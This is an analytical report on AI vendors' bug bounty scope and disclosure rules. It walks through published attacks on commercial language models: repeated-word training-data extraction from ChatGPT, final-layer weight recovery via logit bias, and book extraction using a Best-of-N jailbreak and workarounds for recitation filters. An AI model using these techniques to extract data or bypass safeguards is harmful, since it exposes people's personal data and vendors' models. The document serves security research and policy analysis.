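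Anthropic promises an acknowledgment under its security bounty, but that promise may not extend to the jailbreaks it asks people to email. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of December 5, one researcher complains that the company does not answer such emails. In July, the researcher and collaborators from the CERT group at the Software Engineering Institute had described several ways around Claude's safeguards, at least one of which reportedly still works. This is one person's account, and a company can act on a report without replying to it. Anthropic had announced a team in June to monitor "key jailbreak submission channels" around the clock, but a researcher who gets no reply can't tell whether the email address is one of them.

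### Meta's line on training data

Meta has run a bug bounty since 2011 and opened it to its generative AI features in 2023. In 2024 it clarified which findings about its language models it wanted. In *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), Meta invites reports of privacy or security issues in these models, including the extraction of training data "through tactics like model inversion or extraction attacks". In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct its training data, such as a recognizable face from a face-recognition system.

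Meta still had nearly the same sentence on its scope page in April 2026, so researchers who recover private text from a Meta model know that the company wants the report. The sentence is the clearest current commitment on the subject among the large vendors. Google's published categories no longer include such a line, and Microsoft puts the attack under a broader category.

A researcher who reports training data extracted from a Meta model does not know what the report will earn. Meta sets bounties at its discretion, with a minimum of $500, and its list of maximum rewards has no entry for training data. The list does include findings that expose similar information. Meta pays up to $10,000 for contact-point deanonymization, which presumably means identifying the person behind a phone number or email address. The maximum base reward is $30,000 for flaws in its advertising tools that reveal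 personal details such as names and phone numbers. A report of a memorized phone number might reasonably earn something in that range or only the minimum.

Unlike Google in 2023, Meta does not say that the extracted data must be sensitive and non-public. A similar requirement probably applies in practice, because Meta's scope page treats anything a person has shared publicly as public information, not a leak. A researcher who got a model to recite someone's public Facebook post would therefore be unlikely to earn a reward, but one who got it to recite a private message should.

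The word "extraction" in Meta's sentence refers to training data, and Meta does not list model theft separately. This hardly mattered for much of the program's life, because anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama models. Open weights make training-data extraction easier to test, since a researcher can run the model on their own computer, send it any number of prompts and read the exact probability it gives to each word. But they also make problems harder to fix, because Meta cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded and can only change the next model.

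Meta's *Terms & conditions* prohibit researchers from accessing data from anyone's account without written consent and require a good-faith effort to avoid privacy violations. Extraction involves no account, so the consent rule doesn't restrict it. The privacy rule is harder to reconcile with an invitation to recover training data, which may well include someone's private details. Meta advises researchers to ask before doing anything its terms don't address, which would be sensible here.

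Meta provides a feedback form for risky text that a model generates and directs only bugs and security concerns to its bounty program. It has received "several impactful reports" about its generative AI tools but has not described them, so it is unclear whether any involved training data. Across the whole program in 2024, Meta paid more than $2.3 million for nearly 600 of almost 10,000 reports, an average of nearly $4,000 per paid report.

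### A survey of 264 vendors

Anthropic, Meta and the three companies discussed above are large and unusually explicit about AI, so a study by Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh gives a better idea of the rest of the industry. They compiled a list of 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories, then searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found policies for 168 companies, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws, and no disclosure channel for the other 96.

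The authors divided the AI-related text of those 48 policies into 422 passages, each expressing one idea, and labeled them by theme. To check that the labels were consistent, two of them independently labeled the same 100 passages, chosen at random, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of passages on which they agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. They obtained κ = 0.816. If chance alone would have produced agreement on 20 percent of the passages, for example, they actually agreed on about 85 percent. One author then labeled the remainder alone.

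These are the counts for the types of finding that matter most here, with ordinary unauthorized access to data for comparison.

| Type of finding | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data access** | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| **Model extraction** | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| **Inference attacks** | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| **Information disclosure** | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| **Prompt injection** | 10 | 4 | 71% |
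| **Data leakage** | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| **Harmful or insecure output** | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| **Jailbreaks** | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| **False statements** | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 90 percent figure for model extraction means that nine of the ten mentions of it put it in scope, not that 90 percent of vendors accept such reports. Nine vendors would be 19 percent of those that mentioned AI and about 3 percent of the full sample. The great majority did not mention model extraction. Some of them might accept a report under their general rules, but a researcher could not know that from reading the policy.

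With counts this small, one company can change a percentage considerably. If one of the two policies that excluded data leakage had included it, the share in scope would have been 83 percent instead of 67. The gap between model extraction and jailbreaks would remain after a few such changes, but the order of inference attacks, information disclosure and data leakage could change. A report of training-data extraction could fall under any of those three categories.

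Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty but pays for them through a separate program, so a table that lists them only as in or out of scope would be incomplete. The study also found ten vendors with private programs, whose scope only invited researchers could see.

Piao and colleagues classify 46 vendors as proactive because they clarify how they handle AI reports, and 115 as silent because they don't mention them. They classify the other 103 as "restrictive", but that group includes 96 companies with no reporting channel, so only about seven could have rejected AI reports outright. The label makes the industry sound more hostile than it is, since most vendors are better described as neglecting AI reports than refusing them.

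Vendors that accepted AI findings usually paid at least as much for them as for other flaws. Of 33 programs with public reward information for AI flaws, 20 paid the same, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of comparable severity, and four paid less. No program's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a conventional one. Some 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI included a legal safe harbor, compared with 18 percent of the others.

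The data end in August 2025, two months before Google opened its dedicated program and seven months before OpenAI opened its safety program. The sample therefore includes Google's earlier policy, which had separate lines for training data and for a model's exact weights. A new count might show less explicit coverage of training data at Google and more coverage of proprietary information at OpenAI.

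### From first attack to first rule

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with academic research. The first academic extraction attack dates from 2016, and vendors first put such attacks in scope in 2023, when Google and Microsoft both published rules for AI findings.

The seven-year gap probably overstates how slow vendors were. Many companies in the sample are young, and some had nothing to protect in 2016. The start and end of the gap also each depend on a single earliest case, and a company could have accepted an extraction report in 2019 under its general rules without using the term.

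It can also be hard to date a policy's contents. The study reports that the software company Asana added prompt injection to its eligible findings in June 2020, about two years before security researchers named the attack. Either the date is wrong or the study uses a modern label for older wording.

The pace of later changes is better evidence because it doesn't depend on one company. Three vendors made AI-related changes to their policies in 2021 and 2022 combined, seven did in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024. More than fifteen did in the first eight months of 2025, and seven of those were addressing AI flaws for the first time.

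## Published attacks and what each program would pay for them

Researchers have published successful attacks on several commercial models. Three of these attacks raise most of the difficult questions about how the vendors' rules apply. One recovered strangers' contact details from ChatGPT, another recovered a layer of weights from OpenAI's models, and a third recovered nearly complete novels from Claude. No vendor appears to have paid a bounty for any of them or ruled publicly on whether its program covered them, so what they would earn has to be inferred from the rules.

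### The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that got ChatGPT to output memorized text by asking it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The model repeated the word several hundred times and then diverged, usually into nonsense but sometimes into passages from its training data. Developers train such a model to continue internet text before training it to act as a chat assistant, and the long repetition apparently pushed it back toward continuing text. Only words that form a single token had this effect, and "company" produced training data more than 164 times as often as "know".

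The team could not see ChatGPT's training set, so it combined several public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched that for matches. It counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched. To set that threshold, the team checked news articles too recent to be in the collections. Apart from direct quotations, no match was longer than 25 tokens, and the team doubled that number to be safe.

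The researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. These included code, paragraphs from novels, a Bitcoin address and a person's email signature with contact details. The team checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9 percent, or about 2,500, contained some that the model had memorized. The researchers report only dozens of individuals, however. Their search also covered items such as fax numbers and web addresses, which may partly explain the difference.

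Programs such as Google's base rewards partly on how many people are at risk, so it matters how much more text an attacker could have recovered. The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next memorized output will be new. It divides the number of passages seen exactly once by the total number of memorized outputs, counting repeats. About 93 percent of the recovered passages had appeared once and most of the others only a few times, so the estimate is roughly four in five, and the attack was far from recovering everything. Nasr and colleagues calculated a lower bound of 1.5 million memorized 50-token sequences but thought hundreds of millions more likely.

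Milad Nasr noticed the odd behavior on July 11, 2023, and by July 31 the team had matched some of the output to public training data, according to its blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. The team sent OpenAI a draft on August 30, waited 90 days and published on November 28. ChatGPT refused the prompt when a reporter tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. The fix may not have reached every version of the model, since The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that the attack still had some success through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

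### Recovering a model's final layer

A language model chooses its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It computes these scores in one last step, by multiplying a fixed matrix W by a hidden vector g(p), a shorter list of numbers that depends on the prompt p:

z = W g(p).

W has l rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and h columns, one for each number in the hidden vector. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) relies on h being much smaller than l.

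Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. The rows of W are (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (2, −1) for D. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 0). An attacker sees neither the matrix nor the hidden vectors, only these scores:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **B** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
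| **C** | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| **D** | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The third column is twice the first minus the second, and the column for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two. The columns therefore have rank 2, meaning that only two of them are independent, and this rank is the hidden size. For a real model, the attacker collects more than h sets of scores and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors make this count unreliable, so the attacker instead looks for the point at which additional directions in the data suddenly become negligible. On an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

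The first two columns also reveal the matrix, up to multiplication by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. Their rows, for tokens A to D, are (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0). The multiplication preserves the relations between rows, so in both the true and recovered matrices, C's row is the sum of A's and B's, and D's is twice A's minus B's. More queries would not identify the true matrix, because a model with the recovered matrix and suitably adjusted hidden vectors would give exactly the same answers.

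Commercial interfaces did not show all the scores. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. By adding a large bias B to token i, an attacker could lift it into the top five beside a reference token R. The log probabilities y of the two tokens contain the same normalizing term, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

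z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B.

One query could compare four tokens with the reference token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would therefore take about 25,000 queries for each prompt, although the team also found how to get several sets of scores from one query.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the full final-layer projection matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and found their hidden sizes to be 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, it recovered only the hidden size, for $200 and $800. Recovering their full matrices would have cost an estimated $2,000 and $8,000.

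The researchers thought of the method in 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services, according to their blog post, which shares the title of their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They notified the affected vendors in December 2023. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights and deleted the data after OpenAI confirmed the results. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo. Finlayson and colleagues, who found the same weakness independently, spent under $1,000 to estimate that size at about 4,096 and published the estimate in *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

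Google changed its interface after the 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited the use of biases and log probabilities in the same query. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about a tenth as much when both are available, so the change made the attack more expensive but did not fully prevent it. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, and its models were not vulnerable.

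### Extracting novels from four chatbots

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether commercial models would reproduce whole books. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the answer roughly matched the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused or reached the end, or the query budget ran out.

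Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the team used a jailbreak called Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered versions of a request, with changed capitals, shuffled words or digits in place of letters. If each version has a probability p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N works is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

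A version that works on average once in 200 attempts has about a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 258 attempts. These results are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | none | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| **Grok 3** | none | 70.3% | $8.16 |
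| **GPT-4.1** | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The share recovered is m/|B|, where |B| is the number of words in the book and m is the number that the model reproduced in order, in nearly exact blocks of at least 100 words. This measure is conservative because it ignores shorter matches and passages reproduced out of order. As a control, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and all four models failed to continue it.

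The results do not rank the companies, because the team used different settings for each model. The team also mostly chose books that an earlier study found one of Meta's open models had heavily memorized. Even so, most of the experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. Claude produced more than 94 percent of four books, two of them still under copyright in the United States. GPT-4.1 usually stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it produced more when the team started again at each chapter and retried after refusals.

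On September 9, 2025, the researchers notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok. The first three acknowledged the report. During the 90-day wait that followed, Google replaced its AI criteria with a dedicated program. By November 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface, though Anthropic may have been retiring an old model rather than responding to the report. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the wait ended on December 9, and the team published in January 2026.

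### Verdicts under each program's rules

The table treats each attack as if it had succeeded against the vendor's own confidential model, even where the researchers tested someone else's. The verdicts are interpretations of the rules, not decisions by the vendors. A dash marks a date for which the vendor has no known rule on the subject. Dollar amounts are maximums before any bonus.

| Attack | Program | Rules when the researchers reported it | Latest rules |
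|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeated word, August 2023** | Google | No AI criteria yet; under those of October 2023, probably nothing: "nonsensitive/public" | Unclear, up to $15,000: "leak sensitive information without user approval" |
| | OpenAI | Probably nothing: needed a "directly verifiable security impact" | Possible, up to $7,500: "actionable, discrete remediation steps" |
| | Microsoft | No AI program until October 2023 | Nothing if the data are "Public", $4,000 if "Confidential" |
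| | Anthropic | – | Probably nothing: "issues related to model content and responses" |
| | Meta | – | In scope, amount unknown: "model inversion or extraction attacks" |
| **Final layer, December 2023** | Google | Arguable, up to $13,337: "exact architecture or weights" | Nothing: "complete, detailed, and confidential model parameters" |
| | OpenAI | Arguable: "directly verifiable security impact" | Probably in scope, up to $7,500: "other OpenAI proprietary information" |
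| | Microsoft | Probably in scope, up to $15,000: "infer/extract the architecture or weights" | Probably in scope, up to $8,000: same phrase |
| | Anthropic | – | Arguable: covers only flaws in infrastructure and code |
| | Meta | – | Unclear: no entry for model theft |
| **Book text, September 2025** | Google | Nothing: "content appearing to be copyright-protected" | Nothing: copyright is a content issue |
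| | OpenAI | Nothing: model content "strictly out of scope" | Probably nothing: "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact" |
| | Microsoft | Nothing: "designed for public consumption" | Nothing: same phrase |
| | Anthropic | Nothing: unpaid program, no "adversarial testing of our models" | Nothing: "issues related to model content and responses" |
| | Meta | In scope if read literally, payment doubtful: "extraction attacks" | Same |

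Google's current wording comes from accounts by SecurityWeek and VPNHub. Microsoft's wording on architecture and weights comes from a 2024 version of its severity classification, and an earlier version may have differed. The Microsoft amounts under the latest rules are the May 2026 amounts for a high-quality report.

Whether OpenAI would pay for the repeated-word attack depends on what counts as the flaw. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes the exploit, a prompt that repeats a word, from the underlying vulnerability, which is that the model has memorized text and can diverge. A filter that blocks such prompts is the kind of discrete fix OpenAI now asks for, but it leaves the vulnerability in place. A researcher seeking payment would do better to report the exploit and propose the filter, even though the vulnerability is the more important discovery. *Scalable Extraction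 of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later described two attacks that undo a model's alignment and recover training data.

By early August 2023, several other people had noticed that repeated words had a strange effect, and at least one had posted about it publicly, without realizing that some of the output was training data. A strict triager could therefore have treated the prompt as already public when the team's report arrived on August 30. That would have been a poor decision, because the report was valuable for its evidence that the prompt revealed training data. But a program that pays only for previously unknown flaws has to decide whether the flaw is the strange behavior or the leak.

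OpenAI's 2023 exclusion of model output seems a bad fit for the extraction of the final layer, because Carlini and colleagues were not complaining about anything the model wrote. OpenAI had also checked their result against its own records. Showing a security impact was harder than verifying the result, since they conceded that learning this layer had no immediate practical consequences.

### Whether scraped personal data is "non-public"

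Google's 2023 criteria covered the extraction of "sensitive, non-public information" and excluded "nonsensitive/public information". A phone number in an email signature on a public web page does not clearly fit either category, because it is both sensitive and public.

The slash makes the exclusion ambiguous. If it means "or", which seems the more natural reading, anything public is out of scope, however sensitive. If it means "and", the phone number isn't excluded, but the line on what is in scope doesn't cover it either, because that line requires information to be both sensitive and non-public. The researcher would then have to rely on Google's general provision for valid security and abuse issues. Under either reading, the researcher has no clear entitlement to a reward.

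Google's rule makes it hard for any outsider to prove that a finding is eligible. Nasr and colleagues also faced this problem, because they verified their passages by finding them in public datasets. They searched the web by hand for another sample of 494 outputs and found 150. Any finding that met Google's standard would have been among the other 344, mixed with text the model had invented.

Some strings partly avoid this difficulty because a researcher can check that they are genuine without first finding them on a public page. A Bitcoin address contains a checksum, so an address that a model made up at random would almost never be valid. Similarly, a made-up long random web address would almost never work. Such checks would be most useful for passwords and access keys, but the only way to check one of those may be to try it, which would probably break the program's rules of conduct.

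There are reasonable arguments for treating some scraped data as non-public. Training datasets are snapshots, so they may still contain a phone number that someone posted in 2015 and deleted in 2018. The number is then private again to almost everyone, but a popular chatbot can still produce it. In *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications* (Iyer, 2023), the policy researcher Justin Sherman calls the "publicly available information" approach to scraping and training data "incredibly reductive and outdated".

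The repeated-word attack, however, did not let an attacker choose whose details it produced. If the page containing those details is still online, a search engine is a faster, cheaper and more accurate way to find them, so the leak does little additional harm.

A better test would be whether the model lets people get something they could not easily get otherwise. Microsoft's example of training-data reconstruction comes close to this, because it requires a copy that "would not have been possible without access to the model". A signature on a live web page would fail this test, but one that has since been deleted should usually pass, although someone might object that the old dataset can still be downloaded. To earn $4,000, the finding would also have to involve data that Microsoft classifies as Confidential, and it is unclear whether a stranger's contact details would qualify.

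### Whether one layer is "exact" or "complete"

Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact hidden size, a single whole number that OpenAI confirmed. But a model's architecture also includes the number of layers and how they connect, so recovering the hidden size does not reveal the exact architecture.

The matrix is a less clear case, because the attack recovers it only up to an unknown distortion. After the team corrected for this distortion, its version of ada's and babbage's weights differed from the real ones by less than 0.0007 on average, while a random matrix would typically have been off by about 0.02. The distortion is an h × h matrix, so it accounts for a share h/l of the numbers in the l × h layer. In Meta's open model LLaMA 7B, which has a vocabulary (l) of 32,000 and a hidden size (h) of 4,096, that would be about 13 percent. The team showed that an attacker could in principle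 halve the uncertainty, but it had no efficient way to do so.

If "exact" means number for number, the attack does not qualify, because the paper proves that queries cannot determine this matrix exactly. But Google's criteria suggest a more generous reading. They describe the threat as attacks that "steal details about a model such as its architecture or weights", which could include stealing only part of the weights. The corresponding exclusion covers architecture and weights that an attacker has not extracted precisely, but does not mention partial extraction. On that reading, a single layer recovered to three decimal places had a fair claim to a reward in December 2023.

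The word "complete" in the current rules makes the attack much less likely to qualify. The final layer of LLaMA 7B holds about 131 million of its seven billion parameters, or about 2 percent, and the share falls to about 0.4 percent in the 65-billion-parameter version. The attack works only because the last step is a plain matrix multiplication, and the paper reports no obvious way to extend it to the layer before. Course slides from USC INK Lab, a research group at the University of Southern California, describe later work that extracts some further parameters from the geometry of the scores, but still far from a whole model. *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* mentions exposed Google APIs as an example of the category, which suggests that Google has in mind an interface that returns the parameters directly.

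Google thus seems to set a higher threshold for paying a model-theft bounty than for acting on an attack. It changed a commercial interface because of the final-layer attack, yet the same attack would now earn nothing as model theft. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini as intellectual property theft, but neither version of its bounty rules counts such copying as model theft.

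OpenAI's rule on proprietary information has no such adjective, and the best evidence of how the rule might apply is OpenAI's conduct. It asked the researchers to withhold the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo, which makes sense only if it considered that number confidential. OpenAI also redesigned the interface to stop the attack, so it would be hard to argue that the interface was working as designed and therefore had no "vulnerability".

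A recovered layer plausibly meets Microsoft's standard of sufficient accuracy, since the company's definition sets no minimum for how much of the architecture or weights an attacker must obtain. It is less clear that Microsoft would rate the finding Critical, because its only example at that level is a functional copy, and a model can't run from its last layer alone.

### Whether book text is a leak or a copyright complaint

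Google's 2023 criteria excluded copyright issues, so getting a model to recite a copyrighted novel would not have earned a reward. The current program still excludes them, according to TechRadar. Ahmed and colleagues also extracted *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain in the United States, so the copyright exclusion does not apply to them. Those findings would still have earned nothing under the 2023 criteria, because the text was public and not sensitive.

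The usual reason for paying for a report of a leak is also weak here, because nobody loses any privacy when a model reproduces a bestseller, and the copyright owner has a legal remedy. The method isn't much use to a pirate either. Extracting an imperfect *Harry Potter* from Claude cost about $120, and the paper quotes an earlier study's remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book."

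The extracted text can reveal what a company used to train its model. If a model reproduces thousands of words of a novel, the novel was almost certainly in its training data, and most developers keep the contents of that data secret. This can matter in court. In two US cases decided in 2025, the judges noted that the plaintiffs, who were authors, had not shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books. In *Privacy Copyright and Generative Models*, Carlini cautions that such research shows that models sometimes emit training data, but not how often they do so on average. Even so, a researcher might argue that the makeup of a training set is proprietary information under OpenAI's rules. That would be an odd argument to make to OpenAI, which might prefer not to have the contents confirmed.

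The better argument for a reward is that the attacks exposed specific weaknesses in the safeguards that an engineer could work on. Gemini's interface at first stopped returning text when it detected that the model was reciting copyrighted material. The team got around this by reducing the model's reasoning budget and asking it to continue without citation metadata. With Claude, the team avoided refusals by limiting each answer to 250 tokens. Google's 2023 criteria covered inputs that reliably fool a security control, but a filter against reciting books is probably a content control. The jailbreak used on Claude and GPT-4.1 would also trigger another exclusion.

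A researcher who used the same procedure to recover a confidential document would have a much stronger case. This is difficult because the procedure starts from the opening words of the text, and an outsider rarely knows how a private document begins. A bank's standard letter might be an exception because every copy opens the same way, but that similarity also means the model might not reproduce any one customer's copy.

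## How scope affects the choice between reporting and publishing

The teams behind these three attacks told the vendors and waited before publishing, although most programs would have paid them little or nothing. A researcher whose finding falls outside a program's scope can submit it anyway, report it without pay and set a publication date, take it to a third party, or publish it immediately.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes ChatGPT output strangers' phone numbers from its training data, and OpenAI's reward programs exclude the finding because they classify it as model content.

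| Route | Money | Delay | Legal protection | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Submit to OpenAI anyway** | Only if OpenAI makes an exception | Until OpenAI allows publication | Safe harbor, if it extends to excluded findings | On request, if OpenAI publishes anything |
| **Report unpaid, with a deadline** | None | Up to the researcher, often 90 days | Uncertain | Full, through the researcher's own paper |
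| **Report to a third party** | Possible at a few | Depends on the third party | None that binds OpenAI | Varies |
| **Publish at once** | None | None | Weakest | Full |

The second route gives an academic nearly everything except money, and it puts some pressure on the vendor. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study as evidence that outside disclosure makes companies release patches much faster. But that study covered ordinary software, and a vendor can't completely fix memorization by a deadline if no complete fix exists.

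Waiting has a cost, because someone else may find the same flaw. If other people would discover it at random times, at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that at least one does so within t years is

1 − e^(−λt).

If other people rediscover a flaw once a year on average, the chance that someone does so is about 8 percent within 30 days, 22 percent within 90 days and 63 percent within a year. The rate is invented, but rediscovery does happen. Two teams independently found the final-layer weakness, and several people had noticed ChatGPT's odd response to repeated words before anyone published the attack.

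Publishing immediately removes the wait but gives every attacker a working prompt. It would do little for the people whose phone numbers the model memorized, since they can't remove the numbers from the model. Immediate publication makes more sense when the people at risk can act on the news. For example, a company that trained a support chatbot on its customers' messages could take the chatbot offline.

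### What payment changes

Bounty hunters work for pay, so an exclusion mostly affects what they look for. OpenAI's security program paid an average of about $590 per rewarded report in early 2026. If the researcher thought there was a one in ten chance of an exception, the phone-number finding would have an expected payout of about $59, very little for work that might take weeks. A hunter who reads the rules beforehand will probably look for something else, in which case nobody makes the finding and there is nothing to report or publish.

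Someone who comes across the phone numbers by accident has no work left except reporting them, and according to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI's bounty form on Bugcrowd has only four required fields. Even a small chance of payment could justify filling it in.

Academics publish for credit, so a bounty can't replace a paper. The repeated-word and book-extraction teams reported their findings privately even though their attacks were outside the bounty scope. A reward probably wouldn't have stopped them from publishing, since the paper was the purpose of the work.

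These examples are a biased sample because they include only teams that finished their research and published it. A student who read the exclusions, worried about losing an account and chose another topic would not appear among them. The motives of academics and bounty hunters also overlap, since some academics want the money and some hunters build careers on public write-ups.

When OpenAI finds flaws in other organizations' software, it acts more like an academic researcher than a bounty hunter. It generally does not take part in their bug bounties and prefers to report by security email or private GitHub report. It has little need for the money, and staying out of a bounty program may also avoid the program's terms.

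### Who decides when a finding becomes public

A program's disclosure terms can matter more to an academic than the reward. When OpenAI opened its security program in 2023, TechTarget reported that the program forbade researchers from publicly disclosing the flaws they submitted. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported instead that researchers had to keep a flaw confidential only until OpenAI's security team authorized its release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report.

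The second version is more specific and probably closer to the actual rule. It still leaves the decision with OpenAI, because an aim of 90 days does not give researchers the right to publish after that. The rule may now also cover much more than conventional flaws, since SecurityWeek reports that the Safety Bug Bounty follows the security program's rules, with several additions.

OpenAI used softer language in its November 2025 policy on catalog numbers for vulnerabilities. It asks researchers not to share details while it works on a fix, and promises to coordinate a timeline with them once "a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place". Researchers might wait a few weeks if the problem is a coding error. If it is memorization, they could wait years for a solution, or a few days if OpenAI considered a filter on one prompt sufficient. The policy sets no deadline. It also excludes model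 behavior, so the request for silence may not apply to the phone numbers.

The same policy offers credit by name or alias in any advisory that OpenAI publishes. This offer is worth less for a flaw in ChatGPT than for one in software that customers install, because OpenAI may never publish an advisory about a problem on its own servers.

OpenAI applies its strictest terms to the jailbreaks it pays most for. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* put all prompts, completions, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has an excellent reason to keep a working prompt for biological weapons secret. The case is weaker for hiding the fact that somebody broke the safeguards, because publishing it would help the public judge the company's safety claims without helping an attacker much.

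Google's AI program has a pathway for making reports public, according to Longpre and colleagues. Google's form is one of only two in their comparison that ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to. The answer helps a company prioritize, since a flaw that will soon be public is more urgent than one nobody else knows about. Microsoft doesn't pay for flaws that are already public, so a researcher who wants an award has to report first. Anthropic requires written confirmation before a researcher may reveal even that a flaw exists.

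Many vendors are less explicit. Piao and colleagues found disclosure guidelines in 56 percent of the policies that mention AI flaws and 50 percent of the others. Researchers therefore can't learn from the policy when they may publish at nearly half of the vendors that mention AI flaws.

When a program brings a type of finding into scope, it usually applies its confidentiality rules to that finding too. A researcher who submits an out-of-scope finding may have accepted the same rules for no money. One who never enters the program hasn't agreed to them and can choose when to publish. Widening the scope therefore lets researchers be paid for more findings but leaves them less free to publish.

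The unpaid alternative isn't obviously better for a researcher who wants to cooperate. OpenAI's form for reporting content has six to nine required fields, more than its bounty form. According to a comparison by Longpre and colleagues, the content form doesn't allow anonymity and has no process for sharing reports with other organizations or pathway to publication.

A researcher who sets a deadline also needs to word it carefully. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI would deny safe harbor to anyone who used extortion, threats or similar tactics to force a response. Stating a publication date alone shouldn't count, because it is a normal part of coordinated disclosure, but asking for money in the same email could easily look like a threat. OpenAI also requires people who send it encrypted reports of security incidents to share the information "unconditionally". That seems to rule out withholding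 the details until OpenAI promises a fix, but not to prevent a researcher from announcing when a paper will appear.

### Permission to test

A researcher who avoids a program's confidentiality terms may also lose the program's legal protection. The researcher is then left with the company's ordinary terms of use, which can forbid work that a bounty would reward. Longpre and colleagues illustrate their reporting system with a sample report about the final-layer attack, in which they note that the attack potentially violates terms of service on reverse engineering and extracting confidential information. Yet Microsoft's bounty program can pay for an inference about a model's weights.

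If a program puts extraction in scope and provides a safe harbor, the researcher can argue that this specific permission overrides the general terms. That argument is much weaker if the program excludes extraction. It also depends on how the safe harbor is worded, and many vendors don't have one. Other clauses can weaken the permission. Piao and colleagues quote one policy that strictly prohibits any action that could potentially harm the vendor's language-model systems, which a cautious researcher might read as covering a million extraction queries.

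An account ban is a more likely consequence than a lawsuit. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. The company loses almost nothing by banning a researcher, but a ban can end an extraction project, which depends on thousands of queries to one service. It would also hurt a researcher who uses the same account for other work.

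US criminal law has become less of a threat to researchers. CyberScoop notes that the Department of Justice announced four years earlier that it would no longer seek charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Companies can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. It is also unclear what counts as "security research". Looking for a flaw in ChatGPT's login page plainly does, but collecting false or offensive answers may not.

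On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to reduce this uncertainty. Companies that adopt it give researchers authorization and legal protection for testing AI systems in good faith. According to CyberScoop, the framework is meant to help people who study AI safety and unintended model behavior as well as conventional security. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said it builds on the Justice Department's change and the platform's earlier safe harbor.

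Adopting the framework's text doesn't change a program's scope, so a company could authorize research that it won't pay for. The phone-number researcher would then have permission but no reward, which is much better than having neither. If many companies adopted the framework, scope would affect legal risk less and would mainly determine payment. But the framework is voluntary and protects researchers only from the companies that adopt it.

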